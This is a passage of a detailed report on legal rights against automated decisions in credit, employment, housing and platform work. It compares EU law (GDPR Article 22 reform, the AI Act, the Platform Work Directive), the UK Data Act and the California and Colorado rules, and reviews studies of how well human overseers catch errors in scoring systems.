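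Changing the right to a permission makes less difference than it seems to, because both wordings allow automated decisions in the same three cases. Doubtful cases might come out differently, since courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly. The change to the contract exception matters more. A bank with loan officers available would struggle to call automation necessary under the Working Party's guidelines, but under the proposal their availability would be irrelevant. The plumber's bank could leave the refusal to software without asking her, and she would have only the right to challenge it afterwards.

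EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights organisations, warned that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention only a formality. It also criticised a plan to let companies refuse or charge for access requests that do not exclusively serve data protection purposes. The plan could affect drivers who request their data for a dispute over lost work, and they would lose their best means of finding out about an automated decision.

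The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, worked through five compromise texts between January and June 2026. On 11 February, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the proposal. An early Council draft appeared to drop the new structure of Article 22, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this. The draft of 22 June, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), restores the "right not to be subject" in its recital on Article 22. But the same recital keeps the Commission's most important practical change, which concerns contracts. The fact that a human could also take the decision "does not prevent" the deployer from automating it. When several automated methods are equally effective, the deployer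 should use the less intrusive one, but the recital does not extend this comparison to human decisions.

The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Its wording on Article 22 may differ from that of the June draft. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the member states and the Commission. This timetable rules out an agreement before the end of 2026, which the EU's heads of government had called for in March. In early October the camps in Parliament were still far apart (Ströbele Romero 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*), and every line can still change until the institutions agree (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Until a new law takes effect, the present Article 22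 and the CJEU's reading of it continue to apply.

### The British alternative

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since gone further than the Commission proposes. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. According to Rijo, deployers may now take significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards, except where they use sensitive data. A British bank no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or agreed to by the applicant, but it still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the applicant's data.

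The safeguards resemble those in paragraph 3 of the EU article. The deployer must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The British rules are broader in that they apply to all significant decisions that are solely automated, including those that a law authorises. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and lets the government specify by regulation what is meaningful. California has written its own test of human involvement.

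Under the British rules, the plumber would lose any say before the decision is made. She could still challenge it afterwards, but that right protects only the people who use it.

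## Human oversight in EU law: the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive

Human oversight could also protect people who never challenge a decision, because the deployer's staff are supposed to catch bad outputs. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires such oversight for many systems. Adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, the Act gives the overseer a good deal of power but the affected person very little. The Platform Work Directive, which covers people who get work through apps such as Uber, gives rights to both the overseer and the worker.

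### What Article 14 lets the overseer do

The oversight duty applies to "high-risk" systems. Some are parts of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. Those most relevant here are listed in Annex III, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. The list includes software that estimates creditworthiness, filters job applications, helps decide on dismissals, assesses claims for public benefits, evaluates students or prices life and health insurance. The entry on credit excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

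The AI Act covers only AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. Its recitals exclude software that carries out rules written entirely by people. A bank's hand-made points table for scoring loan applicants therefore probably falls outside the Act, although Article 22 of the GDPR covers it.

The oversight rule itself, the European Commission's *Article 14* in the consolidated online text, is mainly a rule about design. The company that develops a system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively, and must supply it in a form that enables the deployer's overseers to do five things. For the plumber's loan, they would look roughly like this:

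| Point in Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | What the loan officer might do |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for malfunctions | Learn that the score is less reliable for people with irregular incomes |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Keep checking files after a hundred sensible scores in a row |
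| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Read 85 per cent as an estimated chance of repayment |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Lend to the plumber despite her score |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | Halt the scoring when every applicant from one town suddenly fails |

Point (d) includes the power to reverse an output, the last of the OECD's four modes of control. But the loan officer holds that power, and the plumber cannot make him use it. The article does not list cases in which he must override a score, and it requires the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Under point (b), he should remain aware of automation bias, but being aware of the bias is easier than avoiding it.

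Article 26 requires the bank, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A loan officer who can override a score in theory, but loses his bonus if he does so often, arguably lacks that authority. The bank can otherwise organise its staff as it likes.

The Act relies on the overseer's judgement for decisions about loans or jobs, but it is stricter about identifying people by their faces or other bodily features. If a system identifies someone remotely, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this check on the grounds that it is disproportionate. Police who run facial recognition on recorded footage may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the output.

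### Notice, complaint and explanation

Deployers that use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to it. This duty is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR because it applies even when a loan officer really makes the decision. Article 26 does not require the notice to include the person's score or directions for disputing it. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

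The same article requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if the logs are under their control. Banks keep theirs under financial services rules instead. For other deployers, the six-month minimum may be too short. A job applicant who learns after eight months that a filter misread her qualifications may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the logs.

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think somebody has infringed the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, a type of regulator that also checks product safety. The complainant need not be affected, so a consumer group could complain about the bank's system without first finding a refused applicant. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures, but it does not have to decide whether the bank should have lent to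 the plumber.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and many systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. People can complain about these systems through the Commission's online form, the *AI Act Complaints Tool*. They must give their names, the country and a detailed description of the alleged infringement. They receive a reference number, and the Office tells them if the case is outside its remit. Complaints about other systems go to national authorities, according to *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* in the trade publication PPC Land. PPC Land also reports that the form's description of the Office's remit omits some exceptions in the law, including certain systems provided by financial institutions. A bank customer could easily send her complaint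 to the wrong place, but the Office can forward it with her consent.

The AI Office can inspect a company, order it to comply and fine it. The fines go into the EU's budget. A successful complaint might improve the system for future applicants without overturning the refusal the complainant received.

Article 86 lets a person demand a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision about her and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of any Annex III system, except safety components in critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. She must also consider that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, and her own view of the harm is what counts. A proper explanation to the plumber would mention the missed payment, and she would then discover that it belongs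 to someone else.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law does not already provide that right. A person subject to a solely automated decision can usually get an explanation under the GDPR, so Article 86 matters mostly when a human was involved. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right. That seems too pessimistic for credit and recruitment, where a deployer can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, but not Article 86, by having an employee take the final decision.

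It is less clear what an adequate explanation must contain. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer federation that campaigned for the right, argues that an explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a manual for businesses from Austria's social affairs ministry, similarly says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. Both documents rely on other laws to provide the means of challenging a decision.

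### What the Act leaves out

The AI Act contains no general right to opt out of a high-risk system, obtain a human review, have wrong data corrected, have a decision changed or receive compensation. An applicant protected only by the Act would be in the OECD's lowest mode, though she would know that the system existed and could ask how it had affected her. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, describes the rights in the Act as limited compared with those in laws such as the GDPR.

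The legislators' reason, in Recital 170, is that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people harmed by AI systems. Whether that is true depends on the case. If a loan officer considered the plumber's score but made the decision himself, the plumber can still have her credit file corrected under the GDPR, but she cannot use Article 22 to contest the refusal.

The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit fills part of this gap. It lets borrowers request human intervention and a review when a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing, and member states had to apply its rules from November 2026. But the directive protects only consumers, so the plumber would not have a right to a review, because she wants the van for her business.

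### When the duties begin

The oversight and notice duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation came into force a week earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

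The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the rules on classifying high-risk systems and the duties in Articles 14 and 26. The rights to complain and to receive an explanation are in Chapter IX, which still applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. On the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86* gives that date for the right to an explanation, and *Article 26* gives the later dates for the duty to notify. A refused applicant therefore appears to be able to demand an explanation already, sixteen months before the bank has to tell her that it used a high-risk system.

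She probably could not enforce it. Article 86 covers decisions based on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the rule that makes the listed systems high-risk, Article 6, does not apply until December 2027. Article 86 arguably applies anyway, because it refers directly to the list, which already exists. A rule on older systems is a bigger obstacle. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed rules begin, the Act applies to companies using it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Every system now in use was on the market before then. Read literally, Article 111 leaves Article 86 in force with almost nothing to apply to until December 2027. The amendment does not address this conflict, so a court may have to resolve it.

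The rule on older systems will matter long after 2027, because a developer that lawfully sold one copy of a scoring model before the deadline can keep selling copies without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A bank could buy such a model in 2029 without having to give its applicants any of the Act's high-risk protections. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

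### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) combines oversight by staff with rights for the person affected. The EU adopted it in October 2024 to improve conditions for drivers, couriers and others who work through digital platforms. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on Germany's plans for implementing the directive, cites an official estimate of more than 28 million such people. The rules on automated decisions protect the self-employed as well as employees. They cover any electronic system that takes or supports important decisions about the work, so a fixed rule such as "block every driver rated below 4.6" counts, and nobody has to show that it is AI.

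Article 10 of the directive requires the platform to employ enough people to oversee its automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them. The directive protects these employees from dismissal or other punishment for doing that job, which Article 14 of the AI Act does not. At least every two years, the platform must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how its automated decisions affect the people who work for it. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, the platform must act, if necessary by changing or abandoning the system.

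Article 10 also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exceptions for contracts or consent. A platform may still let software flag a driver for suspected fraud, but a person must decide whether to suspend him.

Under Article 11, the driver can demand an explanation of any decision that software took or supported, and can discuss the reasons with an authorised contact person at the platform. If the platform restricts his account or refuses to pay him, it must give him written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. He can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise and substantiated reply. If the decision infringed his rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer adequate compensation. It must also take steps to prevent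 similar decisions in future.

| | AI Act, Annex III systems | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who can override the output | The deployer's overseers | The platform's overseers, with protection from dismissal |
| Must a human take the decision? | No general rule | Yes, for restricting, suspending or ending an account |
| Explanation | On request | On request, with written reasons for serious decisions |
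| Review | None | On request, with a reply within two weeks |
| Correction or compensation | None | If the decision infringed the worker's rights |

The directive also has weaknesses. A suspension can take effect while the driver waits for his review, so he may lose two weeks' income even if he wins. He could argue that the platform owes him compensation because those weeks can't be restored, but the platform could answer that unblocking the account was the correction. The review is also internal, so a driver who loses it has to go to court or to an authority. Finally, the directive requires a human to decide, but that person's involvement may be only symbolic, which was the problem in the Uber and Ola rulings.

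Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In April, Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, was still tracking their progress in *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, wrote that it was uncertain how states would implement it. CMS's *From gig to guarantee*, another law firm's guide from before the deadline, reported that Hungary had not yet taken any steps, and Mondaq's *The EU Platform Work Directive* told Irish employers to use the remaining time to prepare. The delay matters because a directive binds states and generally gives a person no claim against a private company until national law does. A driver in a country that missed the deadline can ask a court to interpret existing law in the light of the directive, but cannot invoke Article 11 directly against Uber.

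### How well overseers catch errors

Both laws assume that competent people with the power to override a system will do so when they should. The Joint Research Centre, the EU's research service, tested this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some recommendations came from a system that discriminated, and others came from one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their choices were less biased by gender with the fair system, though their own prejudices still had an effect.

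In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override. Their wish for guidance fits a gap in Article 14, which gives overseers the power to override but does not specify when to use it. The result also has a statistical explanation. Suppose a system recommends refusing 30 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men with equally good finances. A loan officer reviewing one woman's file sees a borderline applicant and a defensible refusal. Detecting the discrimination requires comparing hundreds of files, which is an auditor's job.

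Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found something similar in *No Thoughts Just AI*, also from 2025. They asked 528 people to screen job applicants of different races, with simulated AI recommendations. People who had no AI, or an AI without racial preferences, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, people chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time. Some were influenced even when they thought the recommendations were poor. The participants had no career at stake and did not meet the applicants, but the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also deferred to a biased system.

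In some real deployments, overseers very rarely override the system. From 2014, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and a points table to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

A low override rate does not prove that overseers are careless, just as an overturn rate is not an error rate. Suppose software recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong, and a loan officer overrides 20. If he picks the 20 at random, he corrects about 2 errors and approves about 18 people he should have refused. If he overrides only wrong recommendations, he corrects 20 errors. The override rate is 2 per cent in both cases, so assessing him requires knowing which recommendations were wrong.

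The child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a statistical model to score the risk to a child, and call workers decide whether to investigate. Because of a technical fault, the software showed workers some miscalculated scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores on screen with the correct ones. They found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. A later study of the same hotline, led by Hao-Fei Cheng, found that the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation differed by 9 percentage points, and would have differed by 20 if the county had followed the model alone.

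The hotline workers had information that the model lacked, because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history. The plumber's loan officer probably has only the credit file that produced her score, so he cannot notice the error in it. The plumber can notice it, which is why a competent overseer is a poor replacement for a right to challenge the decision.

### Whether oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable

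Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, drew a more radical conclusion from such research in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that the evidence gives little reason to expect people to perform the tasks these policies assign to them. Some of the policies restrict solely automated decisions, some require that an official keep discretion, and others require the official's involvement to be "meaningful".

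Green argues that the rules can do harm as well as fail. A government may want to use an algorithm that critics consider inaccurate or unfair, and the rules allow it on condition that an official oversees the output. If the official cannot correct the algorithm's flaws, it goes into use with them, and the public has a false assurance that someone is checking. When it goes wrong, the blame falls on the official who could override it, not on the agency that bought it or the company that built it. One of Green's examples is the case of Eric Loomis, whose risk score the Wisconsin court accepted partly because the sentencing judge remained free to disagree with it.

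Green argues for reversing the burden of proof, not for fully automating government decisions. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to review the evidence and reject the algorithm.

The critique has spread beyond academic law. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on a discussion site for effective altruists, bluntly claims that Article 14 relies on oversight with "no evidence that it actually works". The Allegheny studies are some evidence that it can work, but they concern one hotline with experienced staff. An agency that cites them for a very different system has not met Green's demand.

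Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that high-risk systems must meet requirements besides oversight, on data quality, accuracy and risk management, and that oversight under Article 14 is meant in particular to address the risks that remain. This weakens the charge that oversight excuses bad systems, at least once the requirements apply. It does not answer the charge about blame, because an applicant harmed by one of those risks will still be told that a qualified person looked at her case.

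Other scholars accept much of Green's evidence and try to specify what good oversight requires. Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that an overseer needs enough power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. Article 14 deals mostly with power and knowledge. The bankers who told the Joint Research Centre that they put their company first had both, but they lacked the intention to protect the applicant. Johann Laux, an Oxford legal scholar, proposes principles for oversight that assume overseers should not simply be trusted. They would have to justify their decisions, serve limited terms, decide collectively where possible and be accountable to others. That would be expensive for a bank making thousands of small loans a day, but Green would probably reply that the expense is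 part of the system's true cost.

### What affected people think of oversight

Oversight might still be worth having if it made people feel fairly treated. Mireia Yurrita tested this in experiments described in her doctoral thesis, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025). In the main experiment, which she and her colleagues first published in 2023, 267 participants recruited online read about an algorithm that decided loan applications. The researchers varied whether the process included an explanation, human oversight and a way to appeal, and whether the stakes were high or low. Participants then rated the process's informational fairness, which concerns how well it informs applicants, and its procedural fairness, which concerns how it treats them.

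Explanations raised informational fairness, and the possibility of appeal raised procedural fairness. Both kinds of fairness contributed to how fair the process seemed overall. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had any effect, but with 267 people spread over many combinations, they could have missed a small one. Participants' comments suggest why oversight might not have made a clear difference. Some welcomed a human who could consider personal circumstances, but others worried about delay and inconsistent treatment.

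Finding no effect led Yurrita to examine human involvement more closely, through interviews and then a larger survey. This time she found that human involvement did make decisions seem fairer. People's judgements depended on who the decision makers were, whether they seemed able, well-meaning and honest, what type of model they used and where the data came from. She concludes that human involvement should mean more than an official taking the final decision. The two results are compatible if people care who is involved and what those people do, and learn too little about either when told only that a human supervises the system.

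Fairness ratings don't measure whether decisions were right. A bank could raise its ratings by adding an appeal form that nobody reads, and the ratings might not rise if an overseer corrected half of all errors without telling anyone.

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to short-term guests. They based the interview scenario on a system that Amsterdam designed but never used. When someone reported an address, a machine-learning model would estimate the probability that it was being let illegally to tourists. The researchers told participants that the system had flagged them, and asked what they would contest, how they would make their case and what information they would need.

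When they imagined appealing, the participants wanted to talk to officials and outside advisers to make sense of the information, and they looked for support from the city and from other people the system had flagged. They also wanted to know who in the administration was responsible for what. These were hypothetical answers from people with a home to let, who are probably better placed to argue with a city than most people on benefits. If even they would want help, a right to an explanation alone is unlikely to be enough for someone with less time or money. The contact person required by the Platform Work Directive comes closer to what the participants asked for than anything in the AI Act, although that person works for the platform.

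## California and Colorado: opting out, correcting data and getting a human review

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR, so people's rights over automated decisions depend on the state and the type of decision. General rules start to apply in California and Colorado on 1 January 2027. California's rules let a business choose between allowing people to opt out before a decision and allowing them to appeal to a human afterwards. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 contains no opt-out, but after a refusal it gives people an explanation, a way to correct wrong data and, within limits, a human review. Both states regulate "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), which includes simple scores as well as machine learning. Nobody has been able to use either set of rights yet, so there is no evidence of their results.

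### How California narrowed its rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024) was much broader than the final rules. It covered software that makes a decision or replaces a human decision maker, and also software that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, meaning that a person uses its output as a key factor. For example, it would have covered software that scores employees if a manager relied mainly on the scores to choose whom to promote.

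Under the draft, even simple software could count as ADMT. A spreadsheet counted if a company used it to run a regression analysis to find out what its best managers had in common, and then promoted junior employees with the same characteristics. It did not count if a manager only used it to add up colleagues' ratings.

Business groups objected. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the law allowed the agency only to clarify people's rights of access and opt-out, and that the agency had instead written more than 45 pages on matters such as bias, explainability and model training. In May 2025 the agency cut the draft back. The final rules apply only if software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A human is involved only if that person:

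- knows how to interpret and use the output,
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains that the agency wanted to focus on a riskier use of the technology, simplify compliance and move closer to the laws of other jurisdictions. The GDPR sets a similar limit. But the change also excluded the most common arrangement, in which software produces a score and an employee sees it before deciding. The experiments with bank and personnel staff showed that a competent employee with full authority may still follow a biased recommendation. A business with such an employee meets California's test for human involvement, so the people it refuses get none of the rights in these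 rules.

A business that involves a human in the decision does not have to give applicants notice about ADMT. An applicant who receives no notice therefore has no easy way to tell whether an employee really considered her case or the business broke the rules.

The agency also removed decisions about insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services from its definition of a significant decision. The definition now covers only the "provision or denial" of financial or lending services, housing, education, work or pay, and health care, in the wording quoted by PYMNTS. California's Office of Administrative Law approved the rules on 23 September 2025, according to White & Case's *CPPA finalizes rules on ADMT, risk assessments, and cybersecurity audits requirements*. The agency says it may revisit both definitions, and IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, quotes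 board member Alastair Mactaggart as saying that "nothing is written in stone".

### The opt-out and its exceptions

Section 7221 of the rules requires a business that uses ADMT for a significant decision to let people opt out, unless an exception applies. The business must give notice by the time it collects the information it plans to process. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the notice must explain, among other things, how to opt out, which kinds of personal information affect the output, what part any human plays, and how the business will decide if the person opts out. It must also state that the business may not retaliate. The National Law Review reports that the business must offer at least two ways to opt out, such as an online form and a telephone number.

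Under the human appeal exception, a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal instead. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, a law firm's summary, the business must provide and clearly explain a way to appeal to "a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision". The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and must consider the information that the person submits. The three-part test sets almost the same requirements for an employee who makes the original decision. A business can therefore have one well-trained employee decide every case, decide only the cases of people who opt out, or hear appeals.

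A business can refuse people both an opt-out and an appeal if it uses the software solely to assess how well they would perform in a job or on a course, in order to decide whether to hire or admit them. The software must work for that purpose and must not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers software that assigns work or sets pay. A rejected job applicant can hardly judge whether the employer meets these conditions, because doing so requires data on many applicants.

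An earlier draft also had an exception for security, fraud prevention and safety. The agency says it removed this exception, although another summary in the National Law Review still lists it.

After a decision, a person can ask what the system was for, how it processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. The business may withhold trade secrets. The rules on automated decisionmaking technology include nothing about correction, but California's privacy act separately gives people the right to correct inaccurate personal information.

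### Whether an appeal is a fair substitute for an opt-out

A right to appeal may help more of the people who need it than a right to opt out, because they already know that the decision went against them. Suppose a landlord's software handles 1,000 applications and wrongly refuses 40 people. If 5 per cent of applicants opt out, about 2 of those 40 avoid the software, and an employee may still refuse them. Now suppose the landlord offers appeals instead. If 20 per cent of the 40 appeal and half of those win, the landlord corrects 4 refusals. These rates are invented, and if only 5 per cent appealed, the landlord would correct just one. But people would plausibly rather dispute a refusal than fill in a form to prevent one.

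An appeal also gives the applicant a second chance, because she can ask a human to review her application if the software refuses her the apartment. If she opts out, she gives up the chance that the software will accept her and depends on an employee who may be slower or more prejudiced. The business benefits from appeals too, because its employees review only disputed refusals, not applicants the software would have accepted.

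One argument against letting an appeal replace the opt-out is that the exception does not require the landlord to hold the apartment during the appeal. The applicant may also not realise that she can appeal. The 2024 draft would have required a notice after an adverse decision, but the agency deleted that requirement, so she may have to remember a notice she saw when she applied. The reviewer also starts with a refusal and a low score, and may judge her less favourably than someone reviewing a file without a score.

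Some people object to any automated decision about them, even a correct one. An appeal doesn't help them, because it comes after the software has processed their data and made the decision. Opting out may also help them less than it appears to. If an employee who passes the three-part test makes the decision, the scoring software no longer counts as ADMT, so on a literal reading the employee may still consult the score that the applicant tried to avoid. The notice has to describe the alternative process, so a careful applicant could find out in advance whether this will happen.

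A quick appeal is probably better than an opt-out for someone who only wants the right result, provided the business can still give her what it refused, but it can't replace an opt-out for someone who wants to avoid automated judgement. California lets the business choose which of the two to offer, and the business has a reason to prefer the one fewer people will use.

### What Colorado gives people instead

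Colorado passed a much more ambitious law in 2024. It imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems, according to the law firm blog Byte Back (2026). On 14 May 2026, before that law had taken effect, the governor signed a replacement. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the replacement drops the duty of care and the requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments. The remaining provisions mostly concern informing people and letting them respond.

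Its scope is nonetheless wider than California's in several respects:

| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses with revenue above about 28 million dollars, those that process the data of 100,000 or more people or households a year, and those that earn over half their revenue from selling or sharing data | Organisations of any size doing business in the state, including non-profits |
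| Part played by the software | Replaces or substantially replaces a human | Materially influences the decision |
| Fields covered | Lending, housing, education, employment, health care | The same, plus insurance, essential government services and public benefits |
| Outcomes covered | Provision or denial | Also eligibility, selection, and prices or terms bad enough to limit access |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines "materially influence" to mean that the output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law can therefore still apply when an employee makes the final decision. However, most of the Act does not apply to hospitals and health insurers covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they act as employers or use ADMT to assess a patient for financial assistance. Insurers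 subject to Colorado's separate rules on insurance algorithms count as already complying.

Before using a covered system, the deployer must tell people about it and explain how to get more information. A prominent public notice, such as a link beside an online application form, is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send them a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also tell them their rights and how to request details such as the system's name, its developer and the sources of their data. A deployer that withholds a trade secret must tell them that it is withholding information.

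She can then ask for instructions on how to see and correct the personal data behind the decision. The right to correction covers data that are factually wrong or materially inaccurate, but not opinions, predictions, scores or "protected evaluations". A landlord would have to correct a false record of unpaid rent, but not the low score that the software calculated from it. The distinction makes some sense, because no bank statement or court file can show what the score should be. But the Act doesn't expressly require the deployer to run the software again with the corrected data.

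Her other right is to a "meaningful human review" and reconsideration. The reviewer must have the training for it and the authority to change the decision, look at the available relevant primary evidence, and know the main factors behind the output. The definition also bars the reviewer from simply accepting the result: they must not "default to the system output", a requirement missing from California's three-part test. But the deployer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the Act does not define. A company that refuses thousands of people a week could argue that proper reviews would cost too much. If that argument succeeded, the right would be weakest where software decides the most cases.

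Deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years, compared with the six months the EU's AI Act requires for logs.

### The October draft rules and their critics

The Act requires Colorado's attorney general to adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by 1 January 2027. The attorney general published a first draft on 11 August 2026 and promised, on the page *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, a revised version by 23 September, but it appeared on 6 October. The rules were still a draft at the public hearing on 26 October.

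Much of the argument is about when software "materially influences" a decision. The October draft presumes that it does if the software's output concerns the person, the decision maker reviewed that output and the decision is consistent with it. The deployer can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the decision maker independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A careful reviewer and an accurate system will often reach the same result for separate reasons, and the presumption covers all those cases.

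The objection is logically sound, but someone has to carry the burden of proof. The landlord can keep notes, whereas an applicant cannot know what a leasing agent was thinking. A mistaken presumption also does the landlord relatively little harm, because it does not make the refusal unlawful and only requires the landlord to explain it and, on request, reconsider it.

The Chamber also wants the attorney general to confirm that rules such as fixed cut-offs are not covered systems, on the grounds that they involve no discretion. This would exclude many of the simplest automated decisions. A landlord could automatically refuse every applicant whose recorded income is less than three times the rent without owing them an explanation or a review, even if the software had misread an applicant's income.

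According to Crenshaw, the draft also treats a final score or ranking as personal data that the deployer must disclose to a refused person on request, though the person cannot have it corrected. The Chamber fears that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. A single score reveals little, but many applicants could pool theirs. California already gives people access to a covered system's output, with an exception for trade secrets, so large companies active in both states will have to prepare for such requests anyway.

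The draft would also make deployers name the sources of their data, including individual data brokers. A deployer that does not hold the relevant data would have fifteen days to list every third party that does and explain how to exercise rights against each one. The Chamber calls this unworkable for companies with many suppliers. It wants deployers to disclose sources by category and to list only the third party that supplied them directly. That would be easier for companies, but a person told only that her data came from "public records" would not know whom to ask for a correction.

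The Chamber also considers the human review requirements too prescriptive, and asks for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general has offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw points out that such a statement would not bind anyone, and that the state has published no quantitative estimate of what compliance will cost. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups made similar complaints about timing at the hearing.

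Consumer groups think the draft is too weak. In joint comments, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay call the proposed rules a positive step but argue that some provisions would help deployers evade their responsibilities. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams told the hearing that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

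Kerry Thornhill, a master's student who also filed a comment, made a more detailed request in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, asking deployers to give reasons specific to the decision and to record what human reviewers considered. The Act guarantees a description of the decision and of the software's role, but a deployer could arguably satisfy that by writing, "We refused your application, and a tenant score contributed to this."

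### One rental application in two states

Suppose a teacher applies to rent an apartment from a company that owns 3,000 apartments. The company's own software gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, based on the application form and the company's records of past tenants. The company refuses anyone below 60, and she scores 52. She once rented from the same company, and its records wrongly show that she left without paying the last month's rent. Without that error she would have scored 68.

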